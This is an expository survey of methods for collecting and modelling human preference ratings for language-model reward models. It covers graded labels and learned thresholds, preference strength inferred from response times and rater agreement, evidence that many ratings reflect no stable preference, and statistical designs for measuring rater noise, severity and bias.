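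Random variation between training runs may explain much of the disagreement between rows. Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed, so they could not measure that variation directly, but two results suggest it is large. In their tests with altered labels, RewardBench scores moved by almost 4 points with no clear pattern. Dropping the mirror rule lowered Zephyr's score on HelpSteer3 from 76.4 to 68.5. That change adds three parameters to a model with 7 billion, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the drop.

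They read the success of mirrored thresholds as a sign that people's preferences are symmetric. But Nvidia's raters called the second response slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, which is a reason to expect asymmetry in this dataset. If some of that difference came from the order of presentation, and the training data kept that order, separate thresholds could absorb the bias and keep it out of the rewards. The experiment may have been too noisy to show a benefit from separate thresholds.

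The main comparison also leaves out plain choices, so it can't show how much the grades added. Plain choices appear only in a separate test with Llama and HelpSteer2, where the reward model trained on them misranked 433 RewardBench pairs and the one with learned thresholds misranked 282. That is a large improvement, but it comes from the setting where thresholds did best.

In the same test, the average size of a wrong gap fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues present this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But the penalty on thresholds keeps all the rewards small, and the plain model has no comparable constraint, so some of the reduction comes from the smaller scale of the rewards. If one model's rewards are all five times as large as another's, its errors will be five times as large too. Dividing each model's errors by its own typical gap would make the comparison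 fair.

#### Predicting the grade itself

A model with thresholds can also predict which grade a rater will give. Afsharrad and colleagues say in their introduction that its prediction is within one grade about 85% of the time on held-out data. That figure is for HelpSteer3 validation data, and they used validation data to choose which version of each model to keep. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the model was within one grade 72.5% of the time and exactly right 29.7% of the time. On the pairs it had trained on, those figures were 95.7% and 60.2%.

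Even 72.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because most grades are near the middle. In Wang and colleagues' data, about 22% of pairs averaged to a tie and about 33% to a slight preference. Someone who answered "tie" every time would be within one grade on about 55% of pairs.

Learning rewards and thresholds together clearly beat the older methods, but those baselines were very weak. Afsharrad and colleagues trained the baseline reward models with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, froze them, and fitted thresholds afterwards. These models came within one grade of the label on only 37% to 49% of the test pairs, which is worse than always answering "tie".

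### Why finer labels should help

Liu and colleagues offer a theory of when grades are better than choices. They convert each label to a number from 0 (B is better) to 1 (A is better), with 0.5 for a tie, and train with the soft-label loss. They assume only that, for any pair, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

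Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Many patterns of labels have an average of 0.8, and these are the least noisy ones for three different scales:

| Labels allowed | What raters answer | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% say 1, 20% say 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% say 1, 40% say 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% say 1, 80% say 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

With unlimited data, all three scales would produce the same reward model, because the loss depends only on the average label. With limited data, the finer scales give the model less noise to fit by mistake. Liu and colleagues prove this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. Under their assumption, this complexity is never higher with graded labels than with plain choices.

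The assumption is strong, and it would fail if raters shared a bias toward long answers. It also gives the grade an unusual meaning, which is the share of people who prefer A. If everyone finds A slightly better and gives it a label of 0.75, the average is 0.75, even though 100% of people prefer A.

Liu and colleagues suggest defining the grades in the instructions, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. A common definition might reduce differences in how raters use the grades. But raters would have to predict how other people would vote instead of reporting how strongly they feel. Nearly everyone would choose the response without an obvious spelling mistake, so a trivial correction would get the top grade, which is the problem Whitfill and Slocum found with plain choices.

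#### Tests with artificial grades

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues needed labels at several levels of detail for the same pairs. They didn't collect any from people. A large reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and they drew labels from it that satisfied their assumption by design. They then trained two small models and tested them on RewardBench, averaging five runs:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
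|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the middle option. Going from three levels to five added less than 1 point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. Accuracy barely changed on new pairs from the same source as the training data. For Llama, it rose from 93.3% with two levels to 93.8% with exact probabilities. These results support the mathematics, but they don't show that human grades satisfy the assumption.

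A second experiment looked at ties more closely. Liu and colleagues kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. With nothing but ties, the models learned to give every response the same reward, as one would expect. Otherwise, RewardBench accuracy showed no steady trend:

| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
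| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that including some ties in the training data improves learning. The evidence is better on pairs like the training data, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 93.6% with no ties to 95.3% when half the pairs were ties. The clearest effect was on overconfidence. A model trained only on pairs with a winner and a loser tends to exaggerate small differences, and ties correct this. The average loss of Gemma's predicted probabilities, measured against the large reward model's, fell from 6.48 with no ties to 0.60 with 25% ties.

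The 75% row is perhaps the most useful for someone planning a dataset. Its dataset had only 8,192 pairs with a winner, yet accuracy on RewardBench barely fell. Either the ties were nearly as informative as the other pairs, or training didn't require 32,768 pairs with a winner. Either way, a developer who already has ties loses little by keeping them.

### Inferring strength without asking

Explicit grades take extra effort, and people may not know how strong their own preferences are. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore look for signs of preference strength in data that developers may already have. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and several raters tend to agree more when one response is clearly better. Both signs are rough. Decision time, for example, also depends on how fast the rater reads and how long the responses are.

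Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of these signals, and only among comparable judgements. For response times, it works like this:

1. Group the pairs by rater, so that fast and slow readers never compete with each other. Developers can also group by text length or anything else that affects the time.
2. Within each group, rank the pairs from the fastest decision to the slowest. Very large groups can be split into smaller rankings.
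3. Add an imaginary pair with a fixed gap of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model so that its gaps make these rankings likely.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairwise choices to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the top item, then of the best among the rest, and so on. Each item's chance of being chosen next is its e^g divided by the sum of e^g over the remaining items.

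Say a rater took 12, 17 and 23 seconds over three pairs, and the reward model gives these pairs gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. The chance that the first pair comes top is

e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^1.0 + e^0.5 + e^0) = 0.50

The chance that the second pair comes next is 0.51, and the chance that the third then beats the imaginary pair is 0.62. Multiplying all three chances gives 0.16, so the loss is −log 0.16, or about 1.84. If the gaps were reversed, with 0.5 for the fastest decision and 1.7 for the slowest, the loss would be 3.27. Training therefore pushes the model to assign larger gaps to faster decisions.

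Every real pair ranks above the imaginary pair, so the model is penalised if it gives the rejected response the higher reward. When a group contains only one real pair, the formula becomes e^g / (e^g + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore mix pairs that have a strength signal with pairs that don't.

Inflated grades would do no harm here as long as the rater's grades put the pairs in the right order. If someone says "significantly" where others say "slightly", grouping by rater removes the difference. But if someone gives every pair the same grade, the grades provide no order, and each pair counts only as a choice of the better response.

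#### Measuring whether a model has learned strength

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model orders each pair correctly, so it can't show whether the model has learned how strong the preferences are. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the absolute true and predicted gaps over random pairs.

Take three responses with true values of 0, 1 and 4, so that the gaps are 1, 3 and 4. The table shows three reward models, with the correlation calculated over those three pairs:

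| Rewards for the three responses | Pairs in the right order | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 8 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 0, 3, 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.14 |
| 4, 3, 0 | 0 of 3 | 1 |

The first two models have the same accuracy, but only the first has learned the right proportions. The third has perfect proportions but gets every preference backwards, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Researchers can calculate the measure exactly only in simulations, because it requires the true values, which nobody has for real responses.

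#### Simulated signals and real ones

Kaufmann and colleagues' main result comes from a simulation. They invented items with known values, then generated choices and response times from two models of how people decide. They also ran one of these models without noise. To imitate fast and slow raters, they multiplied the times by a different random factor in each group. ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's results with 61% to 83% as much data. It also had a higher distance correlation, and most of the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the response times.

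The researchers generated the simulated times to depend on the strength of the preference. The experiment shows that the method can extract strength from noisy times when the times depend on it. A rival method that predicted the gap from the time itself did worse than plain Bradley–Terry because it did not account for differences in speed between raters.

The researchers also simulated the signal in control tasks, such as teaching a virtual robot to walk, by ranking pairs of attempts by their true difference in reward. ResponseRank generally did better than Bradley–Terry on these tasks, but with five runs for each setting, the differences were often within the margin of error.

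The test on real data used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models, with four judgements for each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three real signals and repeated each experiment 30 times:

| Signal | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 points better |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant (p = 0.41) |
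| Response time | No useful signal |

With rater agreement as the signal, ResponseRank also matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several raters for every pair, so a developer who currently pays for one judgement per pair would have to pay for more judgements in total.

Response times may have failed because MultiPref's raters also had to grade the strength of their preference, judge several qualities separately and give reasons, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision. A simpler task might give a cleaner signal, but no result here shows that it would.

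The weak result for stated strength matters most to the case for grades, because it tests what raters said. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the result was weak because raters had only two grades to choose from, so many pairs could not be ranked against each other, and because people's reports of their own strength of preference are noisy.

The contrast with Nvidia's data suggests a third. Wang and colleagues averaged three people's grades, so a pair graded 3, 3 and 3 scored higher than one graded 3, 2 and 1. Their final grade therefore measured agreement as well as stated strength, and some of the gain from scaled loss may have come from the agreement. A developer could test this by comparing pairs on which raters agreed equally well but gave different grades.

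## The case that many ratings record no stable preference

Supporters of scores, choices and grades all assume that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, think developers should check whether raters do before deciding how to combine ratings. If a rater answered only because the task required it, neither averaging the ratings nor fitting a separate reward model to each rater can recover an opinion the rater never had.

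Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that human ratings are useless. They sort ratings into four categories, each with its own remedy:

| Category | What happens | Typical sign | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Very different answers to the same item at different times | Drop the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers when only the wording changes | Ask more carefully |
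| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task, or raters understand it differently | High scores for obvious failures, or groups that interpret a question differently | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Similar answers across times and wordings | Train on it |

Repeating questions can't expose every artifact. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, so their disagreement looks like a difference in values even though they are answering different questions.

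### Where the categories come from

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that, on many policy issues, many people's answers to the same question at different times were almost uncorrelated. Later survey researchers found that answers change a lot when a questionnaire includes a "don't know" option, which suggests that some people had been giving an opinion only to be cooperative.

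The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, though the two descriptions mean the same thing.

Preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein documented in 1971, is the most awkward finding for the debate over rating formats. Someone offered a 90% chance of $4 or a 10% chance of $40 may choose the safer gamble yet put a higher price on the riskier one, perhaps because naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as a conflict between choosing and scoring, but the 1971 experiment compared choices with prices, so it is less certain how far the finding applies to a 0-to-100 score.

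If reversals also occur with model responses, a rater might choose the friendlier of two answers but give the more thorough one a higher score. No single hidden value could then explain both judgements, and choices would not be a cleaner measure of the same thing as scores. Existing comparisons of rating formats would mostly miss such reversals, because Nvidia's raters gave their scores and choices together, and Whitfill and Slocum's labellers could put a price only on the response they had already chosen.

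### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two public datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of very similar prompts where the same person had rated responses to both. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

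That figure is weak evidence of instability, because only 65 of the 136 pairs contained the same response twice. In the other 71, the rater had scored two different responses, and one may have been better. Ghafouri and colleagues later ran a check with the same similarity cut-off, but counted 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683 and found a difference of at least 15 points in 55% of them. They don't explain the change. PRISM's participants began each conversation by rating up to four models' responses to the same prompt, so the larger set may consist mostly of pairs of different responses to one prompt.

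The stronger evidence is a set of 44 pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 pairs by hand:

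| Subject of the prompt | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The researchers called the greeting scores non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would produce them. One rater gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. One case they called an artifact was a response that only repeated the user's words, which one rater scored 47 and 1.

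The 44 cases in the table show that large contradictions happen. The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these cases, but we can't estimate their share of all ratings from the table. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these pairs because the scores differed, and they don't report how often people gave identical responses similar scores.

They also treat the strong link between subject and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they used the subject to help choose the category. If they assume that nobody can have a real preference about greetings, they will count every contradictory rating of a greeting as a non-attitude.

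Some raters may also have had good reasons to change their scores. A polite "You're welcome" can follow excellent advice in one conversation and useless advice in another, and Ghafouri and colleagues matched only the prompt and response, not the earlier conversation. A greeting may look better beside a clumsy one than beside a warmer one. And after the first turn, PRISM's participants rated two responses from the same model together. If the model produced the same text twice, any difference between the scores would reflect careless use of the slider, not a change of opinion over time. These explanations could account for many of the smaller differences, though 10, 50 and 100 still don't look like sensible scores for the same greeting.

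### The same request in different words

The second dataset tests sensitivity to wording. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, and 673 cases in which one person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these cases (35.7%).

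Most of those 673 cases can't show instability in this way, because Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged four of the seven pairs to differ in harm. One prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps. The average ratings were 28.4 and 51.1, which is the direction they expected. The other three pairs, in their judgement, made the same request in different words:

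| Request | People who rated both | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Over the three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

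These are contradictions only if the paired prompts are equivalent, which a single researcher decided. In the app pair, one version is about finding weaknesses "without exploiting them". Ghafouri and colleagues treated a similar phrase in a prompt about self-injury as a real reduction in harm, so by their own rule the app prompts should not count as equivalent. In the reactor pair, one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output. Raters as a group rated the second about 15 points less harmful. That could be a framing effect, or people may reasonably have read the second request as less reckless.

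The contradictions are harder to dismiss when a person rates the plainly worse request as less harmful. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%) from the other four pairs, people did this by a margin of more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues accept, though, that the person may have confused the two ends of the scale.

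They also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded harm prompts. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. The average shift between the two wordings was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few people shifting by at least 15.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistency affects the labels that developers would train on. They divided the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

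inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of as many scores drawn at random from the same rater

A rater with a ratio well below 1 gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and a rater's ratio correlated with their mean harm score at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so averaging everyone's ratings makes the result more permissive.

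A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. Raters who score most prompts near 100 have little room to vary, so they will look consistent whatever they think. Dividing by each rater's own variance partly deals with this. If all of someone's scores lie between 90 and 100, both variances are small and the ratio need not be low. But the correction fails when a rater's scores reach the ceiling on one theme and not on others:

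| Rater | Scores on child harm | Scores on harmless prompts | Mean score | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 35 | 0.40 |

Rater 2's scores on child harm have a variance of 500, and four scores drawn at random from all eight have an expected variance of 1,264, so the ratio is 0.40. Rater 1 is harsher and appears more consistent, but neither rater has contradicted themselves, and Rater 2 may be distinguishing mild cases from severe ones. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at many levels of harm, so an accurate rater's scores should vary within a theme. The ratio therefore measures how uniformly people score a theme, not whether they would give the same prompt the same score twice.

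To test the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. They say that filtering changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and another 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 18.7%, but that sum would not measure the effect of filtering.

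Some labels would change however the researchers divided the raters. If 55 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, a random half of them will have a majority for the opposite view about 12% of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts, so close votes should be common. The fair comparison would be with random halves of the raters. Eleven labels also changed in the less consistent half, which suggests that much of the effect comes from splitting the group.

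Filtering could also remove a legitimate point of view. In Li and colleagues' data, more educated people and those with less experience of online toxicity tended to give lower harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predict the inconsistency ratio, so filtering on it probably wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group. But it would still disproportionately exclude people who see prompts as less harmful, whatever their background.

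### Unstable answers can still contain a preference

Defenders of ordinary preference models can reply that those models already allow for variation. A random-utility model, such as Bradley–Terry, treats each judgement as a stable value plus random error. If a rater's scores for the same response average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 from one occasion to the next, two of those scores will differ by 15 points or more about 29% of the time. The underlying opinion never changes, and averaging repeated scores would recover it.

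This reply works less well for constructed preferences. If a word such as "alarms" raises everyone's score, the error is a bias, not noise. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many errors are of this kind, and the reactor prompts may be an example. The app prompts fit the random-utility account better, because individual ratings differed widely but the two averages were almost the same.

Asking people to make the same choice twice tests more directly whether their preferences are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

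A random-utility model predicts this pattern. If a person independently picks response A with probability p each time, their two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Ignoring ties, a match rate of 73.9% corresponds to choosing the preferred response about 85% of the time, and 58.6% to about 71%. Inconsistent answers would then indicate a weak preference rather than none. But the 58.6% rate for "slightly better" ratings comes from only 29 comparisons, too few to rule out guessing, and the difference between the two grades could also be due to chance.

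Inattention is another possible explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters handled obvious cases sensibly. But someone who passes an attention check can still misread one prompt out of 150 or slip with the mouse. The classification of the PRISM cases doesn't settle the matter either. Ghafouri and colleagues blamed inattention or confusion when a rater gave a high score to a response that merely repeated the prompt, but they would have counted the same lapse on a greeting as a non-attitude.

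Raters are probably much more consistent when the difference is clear. Nearly nine in ten people gave the two harmless Goldman Sachs questions ratings within 15 points of each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two responses were from 1 to 5. When the responses were identical, 46 of 48 judgements were 5 and none was below 4. Similarity is easier to judge than quality, but the result shows people can use a scale reliably when the answer is obvious.

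A group's preferences can also be stable when those of its individual members aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people react to advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated people's preferences about ad placement from each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.966 when the advertising was unlabelled and 0.975 when it was labelled. This is good evidence that averaging many judgements can recover a repeatable signal, though it can't rule out a bias that the raters share.

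Language models trained on human ratings work well in practice, which suggests that many of the ratings reflect real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that errors in the ratings may do little harm in ordinary use, but point out that the people who evaluate the finished models may make the same errors as those who rated the training data.

It remains unclear whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent ratings improves a reward model. Keeping only the most consistent raters didn't improve the best system in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study. In response to its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgements. Dropping the slight preferences lost little if they were guesses, but if they were weak but real, it removed the reward model's best evidence about which responses are nearly equal.

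## How to measure noise and bias in ratings

Developers can measure noise and bias only if they plan for it before collecting the ratings. A single score for each response can't show whether the rater would give the same score tomorrow, or whether a low score reflects a weak response or a harsh rater.

### Designing the rating task

Suppose 20 raters each make 400 ratings on a 0-to-100 slider. A developer could set aside a fifth of that work for measurement:

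1. Give all the raters the same 40 responses, covering the whole range of quality, mixed in with their other work.
2. Show each rater 20 of those responses again, preferably on another day so that they don't just remember their first score.
3. Add 20 responses whose relative quality is known. For example, take ordinary answers and make a copy of each one padded with empty sentences. Each rater sees half of the answers in the original version and half in the padded version.
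4. Shuffle the order separately for each rater. If raters compare pairs, swap the two positions at random.
5. Start the slider at a random position each time, and record that position with the score.

The shared responses serve as a calibration set. Without overlap between raters, no statistical model can distinguish harsh raters from weak answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend overlap, with three to five raters for each response. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 online workers each rate 26 social media comments, including six from a shared reference set.

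### Splitting a score into its parts

With these ratings, a developer can treat each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item quality + rater severity + rater-by-item disagreement + occasion

Generalizability theory separates the variation in scores by source. Item quality is how far a response's average score, over all possible raters, lies from the overall mean. Rater severity is how harsh or generous a rater is in general. Rater-by-item disagreement is a rater's particular liking or dislike for one response. Occasion is whatever changes when the same rater scores the same response again. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) describes the theory's purpose as finding how much each source contributes and how much adding raters or items would help.

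If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up. Suppose they are 120 for quality, 60 for severity, 80 for disagreement and 40 for occasion, for a total of 300. Nobody can observe these four numbers directly, but the design above provides comparisons that reveal them:

| Comparison | Sources of the difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, same response, two occasions | Occasion | 40 |
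| Different raters, same response | Severity, disagreement, occasion | 180 |
| Raters' averages on the shared responses | Severity | 60 |
| All scores | All four | 300 |

In the first two rows, the variance is half the average squared difference between the two scores, because both scores contain error. Subtraction gives the rest. Disagreement is 180 − 60 − 40 = 80, and quality is 300 − 180 = 120. (The raters' averages would really vary by about 63, because 40 responses don't completely average out the other errors, so the developer also subtracts 3.)

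Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from quality. Averaging several ratings divides the variance of each error by the number of times that error is drawn afresh:

| Ratings of each response | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 120 / (120 + 60 + 80 + 40) | 0.40 |
| Five by the same rater | 120 / (120 + 60 + 80 + 40/5) | 0.45 |
| Five by different raters | 120 / (120 + 180/5) | 0.77 |
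| Five by different raters, who all score every response | 120 / (120 + 120/5) | 0.83 |

Asking the same person five times barely improves reliability, because their severity and tastes stay the same. Asking five different people improves it much more, and asking 14 would bring it to 0.90. The last row leaves out severity because it affects every response equally. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which applies the method to automated raters, uses "relative error" for the version without severity and "absolute error" for the version with it.

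Without repeat ratings, a developer would get a single figure of 120 for disagreement and occasion noise combined. All 120 points could come from stable differences of taste, or all from carelessness, and the two need different remedies.

The precision of these estimates depends on the number of raters. With 20 raters and 20 repeats each, the occasion variance of 40 would have a standard error of about 3. The severity variance of 60 would have a standard error of about 20, because there are only 20 severities to compare.

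Small panels can give misleading results. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for 290 items. The annotator's identity accounted for 29.1% of the variance due to random factors, while the choice of model accounted for only 0.7% of the total variation. Claude 3 Haiku's rank ranged from first to last depending on which annotator was dropped. The reliability of the models' average scores was 0.336, and reaching 0.8 would have taken 27 annotators. The 29.1% is a rough figure because three people are too few to establish how much annotators in general differ in severity.

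### A shared bias looks like quality

Like Krippendorff's alpha, these figures can't reveal a bias that all raters share. If everyone scores too high by the same amount, the overall mean rises but all four variances stay the same.

A shared taste is worse, because it can make the ratings look more reliable. Suppose every rater adds 10 points to long answers, half the answers are long, and length has nothing to do with true quality. The bonus has a variance of 25. It is the same for every rater on every occasion, so the calculation includes it in the variance for item quality, which rises from 120 to 145. The reliability of one rating rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and that of five raters from 0.77 to 0.80.

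The padded answers can expose this bias. Each of the 20 raters scores ten originals and ten padded copies, which makes 200 ratings of each kind. Differences in severity between raters cancel out because each rater scores equal numbers of both. With the variances above, the average difference between the two versions would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a bonus of 10 points would be unmistakable. But the method finds only the biases that the developer thought to test for, so a test with padding can't reveal that raters also reward flattery.

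### Testing for round numbers, anchors and order

To measure round-number clustering, compare how often raters use a round number with how often they use the values beside it. Suppose the 8,000 ratings include these:

| Score | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times used | 31 | 24 | 610 | 22 | 33 |

Raters gave the four neighbouring scores about 28 times each on average, so rounding probably accounts for about 580 of the 610 scores of 70. The neighbouring scores are a better benchmark than the 10% of scores that would end in 0 if people used all numbers equally, because if many responses really deserved about 70, the counts for 69 and 71 would be high too.

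A second comparison finds numbers that raters favour beyond ordinary rounding. If raters gave 420 responses a 40, 900 a 50 and 540 a 60, they used 50 nearly twice as often as the average of the round numbers on either side. Rounding to the nearest 10 wouldn't produce that excess unless true quality peaked around 50. Separate counts for each rater show whether it comes from a few people who always answer 50 or from many who do so occasionally.

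Rounding can also make raters look more consistent than they are. If a rater's opinion moves from 46 to 54 but they answer 50 both times, the change adds nothing to the occasion variance.

Anchoring can be measured by comparing the scores given when the slider started in its lower half with those given when it started in its upper half. Random starting positions average 25 in the first group and 75 in the second. If the mean scores are 57 and 63, then a 50-point difference in starting position moved the scores by 6 points, or 12% of that difference. Because the starting positions were random, differences between raters or responses can't explain a gap that large over 8,000 ratings. If the slider had always started at 75, every rating would have been subject to the same pull, and no comparison could have revealed it.

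The same test works for a scored example if some raters see it with a score of 50 and others see it with a score of 100. Since an example can make raters agree more without making them more accurate, the developer should also compare how accurately each group scores the responses of known quality.

Drift is easy to detect when responses appear in random order. Average quality is then the same at every position in the session, so a steady fall in the average score means that raters became harsher. Contrast is harder to detect, because a rater's previous score can also pull the next one toward it and cancel the contrast effect. A regression can separate the two effects if it includes both the average score other raters gave the previous response and the score this rater gave it. For pairs shown in random order, raters without position bias should pick the second response about half the time.

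### Estimating each rater's thresholds

The sum above assumes that severity moves all of a person's scores by the same amount. It can't describe someone who avoids the ends of the scale or never uses the middle. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, can. They treat a rating as a series of steps from each score to the next. In the many-facet version, as Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, set it out, the chance of giving score k instead of k − 1 depends on four numbers:

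ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the response and α is the rater's severity. The difficulty δ accounts for raters scoring some questions, such as accuracy, more strictly than others, such as clarity. The threshold τ_k is how hard it is to reach score k from the score below.

Suppose a response has a quality of 1, the question has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between scores 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, so when choosing between those two scores they would pick the 4 about 62% of the time. For a rater with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is −0.5, and they would pick the 4 about 38% of the time. Software estimates these values from the observed ratings by searching for the ones that make those ratings most likely.

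Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's version gives each rater their own thresholds, which describe how that person uses the scale. Suppose three raters use scores of 1, 2 and 3 for a response of middling quality:

| Thresholds for reaching 2 and 3 | Chance of scoring 2 | Scale use |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 79% | Prefers the middle |
| −0.2 and 0.2 | 38% | Uses all three scores about equally |
| 1 and −1 | 16% | Avoids the middle |

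The last rater's thresholds are in the wrong order. A 2 is never the most likely score from such a rater, whatever the quality, so their scale effectively has only two points. Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech questionnaire included a question about genocide with five answers. According to Sachdeva and Boudol, its thresholds were badly calibrated for human raters, and the corpus's creators reduced the question to two answers.

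Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters made for OpenAI's early research on summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, and raters scored each one from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Agreement was modest, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50. Most raters rarely gave low scores, while Rater 10 was severe and strongly favored the middle of the scale.

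Adjusting for differences between raters changed the ranking. T5 had the highest average rating among the language models before the adjustment, but two models trained with human feedback then moved above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

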